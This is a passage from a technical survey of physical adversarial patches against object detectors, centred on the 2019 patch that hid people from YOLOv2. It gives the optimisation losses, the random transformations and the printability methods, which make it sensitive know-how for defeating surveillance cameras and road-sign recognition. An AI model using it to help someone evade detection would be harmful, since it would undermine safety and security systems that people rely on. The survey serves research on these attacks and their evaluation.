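# Printable adversarial patches: physical attacks on object detectors and segmentation networks

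## What a physical attack on a vision network is

An adversarial patch is a bounded pattern, such as a sticker, a poster or a print on a T-shirt, whose colours an attacker has computed so that a vision network makes a mistake when the pattern appears in front of the camera. The network may label a stop sign as a speed limit, or fail to report a person in plain view. Patches are a type of adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered to make a trained network give a wrong answer. Much of the research on adversarial examples lets the attacker change the pixels of an image file, but a physical attacker has less control. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition in which the attacker controls objects in the scene but has no access to the camera or the software behind it. The printer, the light, the distance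 and the lens can all affect how the pattern appears to the network under attack, which researchers call the victim.

### What the victim computes

The simplest vision network is a classifier, which takes an image and returns a score for each possible class. An object detector has to find every object in the scene, draw a box round it and name it. YOLOv2 ("You Only Look Once"), a common target in the early studies, does this in a single pass. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how the network divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell. That makes 1,805 candidate boxes per image, nearly all of them empty. Each box comes with 85 numbers. Four give its position and size, one gives its objectness (how likely it is to contain any object), and the other 80 are scores for the classes in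 the training data. The software multiplies each box's objectness by its highest class score and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold, which Eykholt and colleagues set at 0.1. Several boxes often cover the same object, so a final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box and deletes those that overlap it heavily.

Other detectors work in two stages. Faster R-CNN, which *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) attacks, first proposes regions that may contain an object of any class, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. In both designs, an attacker who wants to hide an object has to spoil every candidate box that covers it, because one box scoring above the threshold is enough for a detection.

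A segmentation network computes class scores for every pixel and gives each pixel the class with the highest score. Its output is a map of the scene, with areas labelled as road, pavement or pedestrian, for example, rather than a set of boxes. There is usually no objectness score for an attacker to lower, so the attack has to change the labels of individual pixels, often well outside the area the patch covers.

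### How studies count failures

Researchers test a person detector on photographs in which someone has drawn a true box around each person. A predicted box rarely matches the true one exactly, so they compare the two by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a predicted box 100 pixels wide and 200 high sits 20 pixels to one side of a true box of the same size, the two share 16,000 of the 24,000 pixels they cover, an IoU of 0.67. A common rule counts a predicted box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

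Suppose there are five people to find and the detector returns six boxes, which are, from most to least confident, right, right, wrong, right, right and wrong. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are right, here four out of six, or 0.67. Recall is the share of people found, here four out of five, or 0.8. Both depend on the confidence threshold. A stricter threshold that kept only the first two boxes would give a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. In its simplest form, AP is the average of the precision at the rank of each person found (1, 1, 0.75 and 0.8) and a zero for the person missed, which comes to 0.71. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes.

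Now each of the five people holds up a patch, and the detector returns only three boxes: wrong, right, wrong. Precision falls to 0.33, recall to 0.2 and AP to 0.10. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of objects found without the patch that the detector misses with it. The detector had found four people and now misses three of them, so the ASR is 75%. From the same photographs, a study that counted everyone the detector missed would report 80%, and a study that measured the fall in recall would report 60 percentage points.

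Papers measure an attack's success differently. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), which studies road signs, counts an image only if the network classified the sign correctly from the same distance and angle without the attack. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which studies attacks on detectors, divides the number of frames in which the attack worked by the total number of frames in the video. The second measure does not correct for frames in which the detector would have failed anyway, so it needs a video of the unaltered object for comparison.

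For segmentation, IoU compares areas of pixels. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 20 of which show a person, and a network labels only 10 of those 20 as person and everything else as background. The IoU is 10/20, or 0.5, for "person" and 80/90, or 0.89, for "background". Mean IoU (mIoU), the average over the classes, is 0.69, and 90% of the pixels are labeled correctly, even though the network missed half of the person. A patch that hides one small object from the network can therefore leave the overall scores high.

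### Changing the picture instead of the network

Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output. For each training image, the software computes a loss, a number that is high when the answer is wrong. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

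The same calculation extends back to the pixels of the input. An attacker freezes the weights, writes a loss that is low when the network errs, and moves the pixels:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \nabla_x L(x)$$

Here *x* is the image, *L* is the attacker's loss and α is the step size. In a patch attack, the attacker can change only the values of pixels inside the patch.

This procedure needs white-box access, which Chen and colleagues define as knowing the target network's structure and weights well enough to compute both its outputs and its gradients. An attacker without this access can send the target many trial images and work from its outputs, or can compute the attack on a different network and rely on transfer, the effect of a patch on a network it was not computed against. A patch that works very well on the network it was computed against may have little effect on others. Operators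 of real cameras seldom publish the weights, so transfer matters a great deal for any practical threat.

An attacker who controls every pixel needs to change an image very little. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues altered photographs of faces by an average of 1.7 per pixel, and a face-recognition network misidentified the person in every attempt. When they printed a perturbation and scanned it again, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, about thirteen times the change used in the digital attack. A camera adds noise and blurs sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and an oblique view or a change of light alters all the values again. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which printed adversarial images still worked through a phone camera, but the camera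 was pointed almost straight at the page. Attacks of this sort tended to fail once the viewpoint moved.

### From spectacle frames to stop signs

Sharif and colleagues responded by no longer trying to make the change invisible and confining it to an object a person might plausibly wear. They computed a pattern for the front of spectacle frames, covering about 6.5% of the face image, printed it on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck it to real frames. During the optimisation they shifted the frames by up to three pixels, turned them by up to four degrees and used many photographs of the wearer instead of one. They also added two losses, which keep the colours printable and the pattern smooth, and later work on patches adopted both. Three of the researchers wore the frames and escaped recognition in 80% to 100% of the photographs, although one of them needed larger frames against one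 network. When they tried to pass as a particular other person, their success rates ranged from 16% to 100%. The test conditions were easy, with a fixed distance, a neutral expression and a room without exterior windows, and each pattern was made for one face.

Athalye and colleagues turned the small shifts into a general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker lists the changes that may happen between the object and the network, such as rotation, scaling, lighting and noise, and optimises the average result over random draws from that list:

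$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

In this formula *x* is the original image or surface texture and *x'* the altered one. *T* is the distribution of changes and *t* one change drawn from it. *P*(*y\**|·) is the probability that the victim network assigns to the class the attacker wants, *d* measures how different the two versions look, and λ is the weight on that difference. The program cannot average over every possible change, so it draws a batch at each step (40 renderings, in the experiments with three-dimensional objects) and follows the average gradient. The attacker can drop the second term if the patch need not resemble anything.

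The protection covers only the changes on the list. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives typical settings from the literature, including rotations of up to 15 degrees in either direction and scales from 0.25 to 1.25. Athalye and colleagues found that covering a larger range of changes generally requires a more visible alteration.

A classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many angles, and a 3D-printed baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100. Both objects were designed with Expectation Over Transformation (EOT).

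*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) also averaged over backgrounds. A program pasted the pattern into random photographs at random places, sizes and angles, and adjusted it to raise the average probability of a chosen class. The resulting patch was universal, meaning that an attacker could print it without knowing the scene. In a demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence once a printed patch lay beside the banana. An ordinary picture of a toaster did much worse than the computed patches at the same size. This comparison matters because any large object pasted into a photograph can change a classifier's answer. Brown and colleagues did not expect the attack to carry over directly to detectors. A classifier has to pick one label for the whole image, and a conspicuous patch can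 determine that label. They thought a detector would report a toaster where the patch was, and that its output for the rest of the scene would not change.

In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues computed black and white stickers for a stop sign, using photographs of real signs at various distances and angles as well as simulated changes. A sign classifier they had built labeled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" in all of the stationary photographs and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a moving car. They cropped each image to the sign by hand first, whereas a detector has to find the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that signs of this kind did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. It argued that a detector's boxes are never in quite the same place, so a pattern would have to work despite these shifts as well as changes in scale,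 angle and light.

Two groups overcame this in 2018. Chen and colleagues applied EOT to Faster R-CNN and attacked the classification in all proposed regions at once. Non-maximum suppression has no usable gradient, so at each step they ran the first stage, held its surviving proposals fixed and optimised against the second stage. They printed whole stop signs, altering only the red part, and drove towards them in a car park with an untouched sign alongside. In the test of the pattern aimed at "person", the detector found the real sign in all 405 frames. It classified the altered sign as a stop sign in one frame and as a person in 190, and detected nothing there in the other 214. Indoors, the pattern failed at 60 degrees from close up, which they attributed to not having simulated that distortion. The patterns transferred poorly. For one of the three, six of the seven other networks they tested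 found a stop sign in all fifteen indoor photographs.

The other group, Eykholt and colleagues again, attacked YOLOv2 by minimising the highest stop-sign probability across its predicted boxes. Their first patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector reported no stop sign. The patterns were computed against YOLOv2, so the last two rows measure transfer.

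| Detector and setting | Full poster | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These rates are fractions of all frames, including any in which the detector would have missed a clean sign. They still fall a lot from indoors to outdoors, and they fall more for the network that the attackers had not used.

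Stop signs suited these experiments because they are flat, so a sheet of paper can replace the surface, and because they all have the same shape and nearly the same colour. Most objects lack these properties. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), which presents a patch that hides people, lists what changes when the target is a person. People differ in clothing, skin colour, size and pose, and they appear in many surroundings, whereas a stop sign mostly stands at the side of a street. A person may also face the camera or turn away from it. The program can calculate the patch's exact position on a sign, but a body has no one consistent place for it. A patch for people therefore has to work on bodies and clothes that were not in the attacker's photographs, rather than on a single sign design.

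### Four ways to test an attack

In a pasted test, software inserts the patch into existing images, and nothing is printed. The test is easy enough to run on thousands of images with proper controls, and it can show that a pattern affects the victim under the distortions the software simulates.

In a rendered scene, a graphics program wraps the pattern round a three-dimensional model. Experimenters can test whether an attack works from many viewpoints and under precisely controlled lighting, but the inks, surfaces and camera are still simulated. Athalye and colleagues tested both rendered and printed objects. Their rendered objects produced the intended label in 83.4% of views on average, over 200 combinations of object and target. The rate was 82% for the printed turtle and 59% for the printed baseball. Two printed objects are too few to estimate how much the success rate usually drops between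 rendered and printed objects.

In a printed test, the experimenter prints the patch, puts it in a real scene and records it. This can show that the effect survives a particular printer, camera and set of conditions, but it may not survive others, as the difference between the indoor and outdoor stop signs shows. Most such tests also feed the recording to a standalone detector. Eykholt and colleagues note that cars and drones combine the detector with further processing, and that a real system would generally act on a majority of predictions rather than a few frames.

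Only a test on a finished product can show whether an attack changes the output that users rely on, though the experimenter often cannot see why an attack failed. Brown and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app for phones. Their toaster sticker had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

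## The 2019 patch that hid people from a person detector

Thys and colleagues, at KU Leuven in Belgium, designed their patch for an intruder who holds a piece of cardboard, about 40 cm by 40 cm, in front of the body, facing a surveillance camera. If the camera's software raises an alarm only when it detects a person, an intruder who prevents detection can walk past without setting off the alarm.

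Thys and colleagues attacked a YOLOv2 detector trained on MS COCO, a large collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. They had the detector's weights, so this was a white-box attack. They optimised one patch over photographs of many different people, whereas the attacks on stop signs had started from a picture of one sign.

### How the program computes the patch

The photographs came from INRIA Person, a dataset that mostly shows pedestrians at full length. In more varied datasets, such as MS COCO and Pascal VOC, annotators had sometimes labeled a lone hand as a person, and a program cannot place a patch on the middle of a body that isn't in the picture.

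Thys and colleagues first ran YOLOv2 on the untouched photographs and kept the boxes it drew around people. Their program then used those boxes to position the patch, so nobody had to label anything by hand. An attacker could do the same with any footage, including footage of the place they hope to enter. Thys and colleagues presumed that a patch computed for one scene would work better there than a general one, but they did not test this.

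The patch begins as random pixels. At each step the program takes a batch of photographs and pastes the current patch at the centre of every person's box, after changing it at random in four ways:

- It rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees in either direction.
- It scales the patch up or down.
- It adds random noise.
- It changes the brightness and contrast.

These changes simulate what happens to a printed card between the printer and the video file. The idea is the same as in expectation over transformation, but the average also covers different people and backgrounds. Every change has to be differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how slightly adjusting one pixel of the patch would alter the pasted result. The program needs this to calculate how each pixel affects the detector's output.

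The detector then processes the altered photographs with its weights frozen, and the program computes the total loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The first two terms are the losses from the work on spectacle frames: the non-printability score, which keeps the colours printable, and total variation, which keeps the pattern smooth. The third term measures how well the detector still detects something. Thys and colleagues chose the weights α and β, which set how much the first two terms count relative to the third, by experiment. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, changes the patch's pixels to lower the total, and the cycle repeats with the next batch.

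In the version that worked best, the third term is the highest objectness among all *n* candidate boxes in the image:

$$L_{obj} = \max(p_{obj,1}, p_{obj,2}, \ldots, p_{obj,n})$$

Suppose three boxes cover the same pedestrian, with objectness scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The loss is the highest score, 0.9, so its gradient only shows how to lower that score. Once it falls below 0.8, the second box sets the loss and the optimiser starts lowering that box's score. An average would work less well, because it could drop from 0.67 to 0.3 while the first box stayed at 0.9 and the detector still reported the pedestrian. Using the maximum also avoids the problem Chen's group had with non-maximum suppression, because the most confident box always survives suppression and an attack on that box doesn't need to account for it.

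Using the maximum objectness score has a drawback, because objectness does not depend on what the object is. If the highest score in a photograph belongs to a parked car, a patch on a pedestrian can do little to lower it, and the photograph contributes almost nothing to the optimisation. This is probably less common in photographs where people are the main subject, like those in INRIA Person.

### Which score to lower

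Because YOLOv2 multiplies a box's objectness by its class score, an attacker can lower either number or both. If a box has an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.8, the product is 0.72. Halving either number brings the product down to 0.36, below the 0.4 threshold that Thys and colleagues used in their tests. They tried minimizing the objectness, the person score and the product of the two, and got very different results.

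Lowering the class score tends to make the detector label the person as something else. YOLOv2's class scores for a box add up to one, so lowering "person" raises the combined score of the other 79 classes. The easiest way to lower "person" may be to raise one other class a lot, and Thys and colleagues did find that the detector reported their patch as another object from the COCO list. The best-known example came from minimizing the product of the class score and the objectness score. One of the patches computed this way looked like a teddy bear to both people and the detector, and "teddy bear" seemed to overpower "person".

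This could limit where the patch works. None of Pascal VOC's 20 classes is a teddy bear, so a detector trained on that dataset has no teddy-bear score for the pattern to raise. Thys and colleagues concluded that such a patch transfers less well to networks trained without the class it imitates. Their reasoning is plausible, but they published no measurements to test it.

An attack on objectness doesn't need to make the detector see a person as something else. If it succeeds, the box disappears. An attack that changes the class from person to teddy bear leaves the box in place. That might be enough for an intruder if the alarm ignores teddy bears, but a guard watching the detector's boxes on a screen would still see one moving across the car park.

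Later descriptions sometimes blur these choices. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, write the detection loss as the sum of an objectness term and a class term, which is not one of the three versions that Thys and colleagues tested. With a sum, lowering the class score reduces the loss even in a box whose objectness is already close to zero, whereas with a product it barely reduces the loss there, because the class score is multiplied by the near-zero objectness.

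In May 2019, Van Ranst (2019) corrected *patch_config.py*, the settings file in the released code, and wrote in the commit message that reproducing the paper should mean minimising the object score, not the class score. This implies that the earlier setting minimised the class score. Judging by the paper's own figures, anyone who had used that setting would probably have computed a much weaker patch.

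### Results on the INRIA photographs

The numerical results come from digitally pasting each finished patch into INRIA's test photographs, with the same kinds of random change as before, and running YOLOv2 on them. The control was a square of random noise of the same size, pasted in the same way. To choose a confidence threshold, Thys and colleagues drew a diagonal across the precision-recall curve for the untouched photographs and used the threshold at the point where the two met, which was 0.4. They then calculated what share of a surveillance system's alarms would remain at that threshold. The last column below shows the recall with noise minus the recall with each patch.

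| Patch on each person | Recall | Average precision | Recall lost beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | |
| Random noise | 87.14% | 94.02% | |
| Computed to lower the class score | 77.58% | 82.08% | 9.56 points |
| Computed to lower the product | 39.31% | 42.8% | 47.83 points |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26.46% | 25.53% | 60.68 points |

The objectness patch lowered recall by 73.54 percentage points, and the noise patch lowered it by 12.86. Covering part of the body with an arbitrary square therefore accounts for about 17% of the objectness patch's effect, and the computed pattern accounts for the rest. The noise share is 21% for the product patch and 57% for the class-score patch, so any noisy square of the same size would have produced more than half of the class-score patch's apparent success. The noise shares are smaller when measured by average precision, at 8%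 for the objectness patch and 33% for the class-score patch.

Another calculation counts only the people YOLOv2 still found behind a noise patch, and the objectness patch reduced their number by about 70%. By either calculation, most of the effect comes from the pattern, and this is the best evidence in the paper.

The control matches the patch in size but not in colour or smoothness, so a smooth, colourful, unoptimised print would have been a closer comparison. Thys and colleagues also gave only one figure for each type of patch, without repeated runs from different random starts, so the spread is unknown. Only a very large spread could erase a gap of 60 points, but a smaller one could erase the gap of less than 10 points between the class-score patch and noise.

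Newer detectors also lose some accuracy to plain squares. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested YOLOv10 with squares in eleven shades of grey, each half as wide as the shorter side of a person's bounding box. They put squares on about half of the people and at random places in the pictures. Average precision for people fell from 0.59 to 0.52, although the squares had no adversarial pattern. A study that compared its patch only with untouched photographs would have counted that loss as part of the attack's effect.

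Thys and colleagues did not explain why the class score was such a poor target. One possible reason is that their class loss takes the highest person score among all candidate boxes, whatever their objectness. The optimiser may therefore lower the score of a box that the detector would have discarded anyway for its low objectness. The objectness loss can instead target a box around another object, such as a parked car, but in photographs of pedestrians a box with high objectness usually contains a person. The class score may also be harder to lower because the patch has to make the detector favour another class. The paper tests neither explanation.

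#### Why the clean score is perfect

Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own detections on the unpatched INRIA photographs as the correct answers, so the detector was bound to score 100% on those photographs even though it had missed some of the people in them. The figures with a patch therefore measure the share of its original detections that YOLOv2 repeated, not the share of all the people in the photographs that it found.

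Suppose there are 100 people and the detector finds 90 of them without a patch. With the objectness patch, it would find 26.46% of those 90, or about 24 people. Measured against hand-drawn boxes, recall would fall from 90% to 24%, a drop of 66 points instead of 74. The paper's calculation excludes the ten people the detector missed without a patch. If YOLOv2 mistook a lamp post for a pedestrian, the lamp post would also receive a patch and count as a person.

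This is a reasonable way to measure an attack, because one minus the recall is then close to the attack success rate, about 74% for the objectness patch. But it makes the numbers hard to compare with those of other studies. Bayer and colleagues report a clean score of 0.59 for a much newer detector, which looks worse than 100% only because they used human labels and a stricter rule for how well the boxes must match.

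The figures also describe single photographs, while a surveillance camera records many frames of the same person. If YOLOv2 had an independent 26% chance of finding the intruder in each frame, it would have about a 95% chance of finding them at least once in ten frames. Consecutive frames are far from independent, so the real figure could be much lower, and a system that requires detections in a majority of frames might never react. The paper averages over photographs of different people, so its results don't show how likely the detector is to find the same person across many frames.

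### The printed card

Thys and colleagues then printed the patch and filmed people holding it. They published a demonstration video and some still frames, and wrote that the patch "seems to work quite well". They did not report a success rate or the number of frames. In one still, two people stand side by side, and YOLOv2 draws a box around only the person without the patch.

The second person in the picture is a useful control, since it shows that the detector was working in that room and light. But nobody in the published frames holds a card with noise or a plain colour on it, so we can't tell how much the printed pattern contributed. The pasted test suggests that covering the body plays a fairly small part, although it did not simulate the hands and arms around a real card, which also change a person's outline. The printed test shows that the effect can persist when the patch is printed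 and filmed, at least some of the time.

Position mattered in both tests. In the pasted photographs where the patch failed, it was usually not aligned with the centre of the person, and in the filmed test it seemed important to hold the card in the right place. This is unsurprising, because the program always put the patch at the centre of the box and none of its four random changes moved it sideways or up and down, so the optimisation did not reward patterns that work off-centre. Random placement, which Eykholt's group had used for stop signs, would have rewarded them. A patch also doesn't have to cover its target. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (June 2019) describes one that suppresses nearly all of YOLOv3's detections in an image, including those of objects some distance from the patch.

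Thys and colleagues listed viewing angle among the things that change how a patch looks on camera, but rotating and scaling a flat square does not reproduce the view from a camera mounted high on a wall.

They also reported that their patches did not transfer well to "completely different architectures like Faster R-CNN", though they gave no numbers. A patch that attacks objectness does not need to imitate a particular class, but its pattern still depends on how one network computes its scores. Peng (2019), a journalist, reported that within a week of the paper's publication a website was selling T-shirts with the patch on them. He also quoted David Ha, a researcher at Google, who thought such a shirt would be "useless against any system that doesn't deploy variants of YOLOv2". Ha's claim goes further than the paper's tests, but a buyer would have had no evidence that the shirt worked on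 a camera in the street.

Thys and colleagues proposed optimising one patch against several architectures at once to improve transfer. To make the patch more robust, they suggested adding more geometric changes or wrapping it around a three-dimensional model of a person. They also believed that a good simulation of clothing would let them design a T-shirt that made its wearer "virtually invisible" to cameras using the YOLO detector. Cloth proved harder than card. For *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reran the released code on their own videos and printed the resulting patch on a shirt, which hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames.

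### The method after YOLOv2

The recall figures describe one network that was already a few years old in 2019, so they are a poor guide to a camera installed today. Later work has reused the procedure, though. *CAMOLO*, an open-source project for training patches against YOLO detectors, extends the released code. The dataset in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch* (2025), made for testing defences, includes versions of the 2019 attack for eleven detectors, including Faster R-CNN. An attacker can avoid the transfer problem by making a new patch for each network, but only if they know which network to expect.

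In 2026, Bayer and colleagues used much the same method. They froze the detector, pasted an altered patch into the boxes of the INRIA photographs and used the detector's scores as the main loss, with two further terms for smoothness and permitted colours. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and added random changes of perspective, which the 2019 method had lacked.

They attacked YOLOv10, which no longer has an objectness score, so they lowered its confidence in the class "person" instead. The choice between these two scores, which made the largest difference in 2019, does not arise for this detector. The side effect that produced the teddy bear should also be weaker, because YOLOv10 scores each class separately and lowering the score for "person" does not force another class's score to rise.

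Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* that lowering the confidence score alone is too narrow a goal, because the part of the network that positions the boxes still works and later processing can recover a valid detection. They add one loss that pushes confident boxes away from the person's true position and another that interferes with non-maximum suppression.

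The argument is weaker for a patch that fully succeeds, because non-maximum suppression only deletes boxes and cannot restore one whose score has fallen below the threshold, however well placed it is. The extra losses could matter for the boxes that survive, and with the 2019 patch about a quarter of the people were still detected. Pushing such a box far enough to one side makes it count as a miss in a benchmark that requires an IoU of 0.5, but a surveillance system that raises an alarm for any box labelled "person" would still raise one.

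## Controlled tests of the printability and smoothness losses

Two of the three terms in the 2019 loss, the non-printability score (NPS) and total variation (TV), depend only on the patch's own pixels and not on the detector. An attacker pasting the patch into image files could drop both. Both terms come from Sharif and colleagues' 2016 work on spectacle frames, though Thys and colleagues changed the formula for NPS. Later studies sometimes reuse both losses without testing what either contributes. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses squared versions of both to hide ships in remote-sensing images, but its ablation covers only the changes to the training images.

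### Distance from the printable colours

An image file stores each colour as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. A printer can reproduce only some of these combinations, and its range, or gamut, depends on the inks and the paper. If the optimised patch contains a vivid green outside the gamut, the green prints as a duller colour, and the camera records a different pattern from the one in the file.

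To find out which colours their printer could make, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette of evenly spaced colours, a fifth of the RGB range, and photographed it. The photograph gave them at least 10,000 distinct colours, too many to compare with every pixel at every step, so they reduced these to 30 representative ones. They scored a pixel *p* by multiplying its distances to all the colours in this palette *P*:

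$$\mathrm{NPS}(p) = \prod_{c \in P} |p - c|$$

The score of a whole pattern is the sum over its pixels. Thys and colleagues instead used only the distance to the nearest colour in their printable set *C*:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

Suppose the palette contains black (0, 0, 0), white (1, 1, 1) and a brick red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2), and a patch pixel is a brighter red, (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). Its straight-line distances to the three colors are 0.93, 1.21 and 0.22. The 2019 formula takes the smallest distance, 0.22, while the original formula multiplies all three, which gives about 0.25. Both are zero if the pixel matches the brick red exactly.

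Adding a colour to the palette can change the product without changing the nearest distance. For example, a mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is 0.64 away from the pixel, so adding it leaves the nearest distance at 0.22 but lowers the product to 0.16, although the pixel is no easier to print. Product scores computed with different palettes are therefore not comparable.

The product can also leave a pixel at a colour that is far from every printable one. If the palette is the eight corners of the RGB cube, mid-grey is the colour farthest from its nearest corner, yet the product has a local minimum there. Gradient descent on this score alone would therefore leave a mid-grey pixel unchanged. A palette of 30 measured colours is much less symmetrical, so this may never have mattered in practice, but the nearest-colour distance avoids the problem.

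NPS steers the optimiser towards colours the printer can produce, but the printer may still print a given colour value as a different colour. Sharif and colleagues therefore also built a map from the colours sent to the printer to the colours it printed, and used it in reverse. If a printer prints (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) as (0.7, 0.2, 0.2), an attacker who needs the second colour would send the first. Both NPS and the colour map depend on the particular printer and paper. Thys and colleagues describe their set of printable colours only as those that "a common printer" can represent, and someone who prints the same file on other equipment may get noticeably different colours.

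### Smoothness and distance

Total variation compares each pixel with its neighbours below and to the right:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \sum_{k} \sqrt{\left(x_k - x_k^{\text{below}}\right)^2 + \left(x_k - x_k^{\text{right}}\right)^2}$$

Here *x<sub>k</sub>* is the value of pixel *k*. A pixel of 0.2 with neighbours of 0.5 and 0.6 contributes √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5. A pixel that matches both neighbours contributes nothing. Sharif and colleagues wanted a low total because natural images mostly change colour gradually, so a smooth print looks less suspicious, and because a camera is unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately.

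Distance makes the camera's limits much more severe. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, study decals for vehicle roofs, seen from almost straight above. They calculate how many patch pixels fall within the width of one camera pixel:

$$\rho = \frac{R g}{s}$$

Here *R* is the number of pixels across the patch, *s* is its width in metres and *g* is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers. For a decal of 256 pixels across 2 metres, with 5.6 cm of ground per camera pixel, ρ is 7.17. Each camera pixel therefore averages a square about seven patch pixels wide, and the decal is about 36 camera pixels across. A checkerboard of single black and white patch pixels would appear nearly uniform grey in the image, but blocks 30 patch pixels wide would still be visible. Software that shrinks an image to the detector's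 input size averages neighbouring pixels in a similar way, so fine texture can disappear even in a pasted test.

TV penalises a sharp edge no more than a gradual change of the same size. Along a single row, a change from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the loss whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of 0.1, so a patch made of a few flat areas with hard borders has a low TV. Liu and colleagues also call their loss TV, but they square the differences, so the jump still adds 1 while the ten steps together add only 0.1. Their version therefore favours blurred transitions over sharp ones.

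The smoothest possible patch is a single flat colour, with a TV of zero, but it can do little more than cover part of the object. The grey squares that Bayer and colleagues tested reduced a detector's accuracy only slightly. The attacker has to choose a TV weight that removes fragile detail without flattening the pattern the attack depends on.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, give 2.5 as the 2019 weight on TV and use it themselves. The effect of this weight depends on whether the program sums or averages the pixel values. If each pixel of a 100 by 100 patch contributes 0.05, the formula above gives a sum of 500 and a weighted term of 1,250, while the objectness loss cannot exceed 1. Averaging would give 0.05 and a weighted term of 0.125. The weight makes sense only with something like the average, so anyone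 who used it with the published formula would probably get a nearly uniform square.

### The 2019 patch without its printability loss

When Bagley and colleagues removed NPS, the printability loss, from the 2019 method, the resulting patch was much weaker in a pasted test. On the INRIA test photographs, YOLOv2's average precision was 24.97% with the ordinary 2019 patch, 44.60% with the version computed without NPS and 92.23% with random pixels. Lower precision means a stronger attack. Removing NPS should have helped the attack in a pasted test, or at least done no harm, because the optimiser could then use every colour.

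One explanation is that the loss steers the optimiser away from poor solutions. But the comparison may not isolate the effect of NPS. Bagley and colleagues generated the patch without NPS themselves, but their figure for the ordinary patch is very close to the 25.53% that Thys and colleagues reported, so they may have used the original 2019 patch as the reference. If so, the two patches also came from separate training set-ups. They report only one patch of each kind, so it is hard to say how much of the 20-point gap is due to chance. The result does suggest that an attacker can't count on getting a stronger patch by ignoring printability.

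It also leaves untested the main purpose of NPS, which is to reduce the damage done by printing. A direct test would be to print one patch computed with the loss and one without it, and film both in the same place. Bagley and colleagues ran their measured physical tests on a display, and Shrestha and colleagues printed only a patch that was already limited to their printer's colours.

### Measuring a printer's colours

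Shrestha and colleagues measured, in simulation, how much effectiveness an attacker loses by using only colours that a particular printer can make. Sharif and colleagues had already photographed a printed palette for the spectacle-frame study, so Shrestha and colleagues aren't quite right to describe the palette in earlier work, including that study, as a fixed reference and not a measurement of the printer. Their study goes further by restricting the optimiser to the measured colours and comparing the resulting patch with one computed the same way without that restriction.

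They printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours on the material they planned to use, then scanned it. Four markers at the corners let the software straighten the scan and find each square. They then compared the requested and scanned colours in CIELAB, a system that describes a colour by its lightness and its position on two axes, green to red and blue to yellow. Distance from the grey centre of these axes is called chroma and corresponds roughly to how vivid the colour looks. They measured colour differences with CIEDE2000, which adjusts CIELAB distances to match human judgement. A difference of about 1 is close to the smallest that people can see.

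The median difference between the requested and scanned colours was 14.4, and for one colour in twenty it was at least 24.9. Mean chroma fell by about 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7. A patch computed as if every colour were printable could therefore look quite different on the vehicle.

These figures come from one printer, one material and one scanner, and the scanner has its own colour response. Daylight and an airborne camera would change the colours further. The optimisation accounts for some of this by simulating the material's reflectance, its gloss and the lighting with new random values at each step, as in expectation over transformation.

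For the optimisation itself, they reduced the measured colours to eight "inks", which here means permitted colours and not cartridges. The program converts the patch to permitted colours before pasting it into an image, so the restriction is strict, whereas NPS is only a penalty that the optimiser can accept if the attack gains enough. They also added a loss that lowers the distance to the nearest ink:

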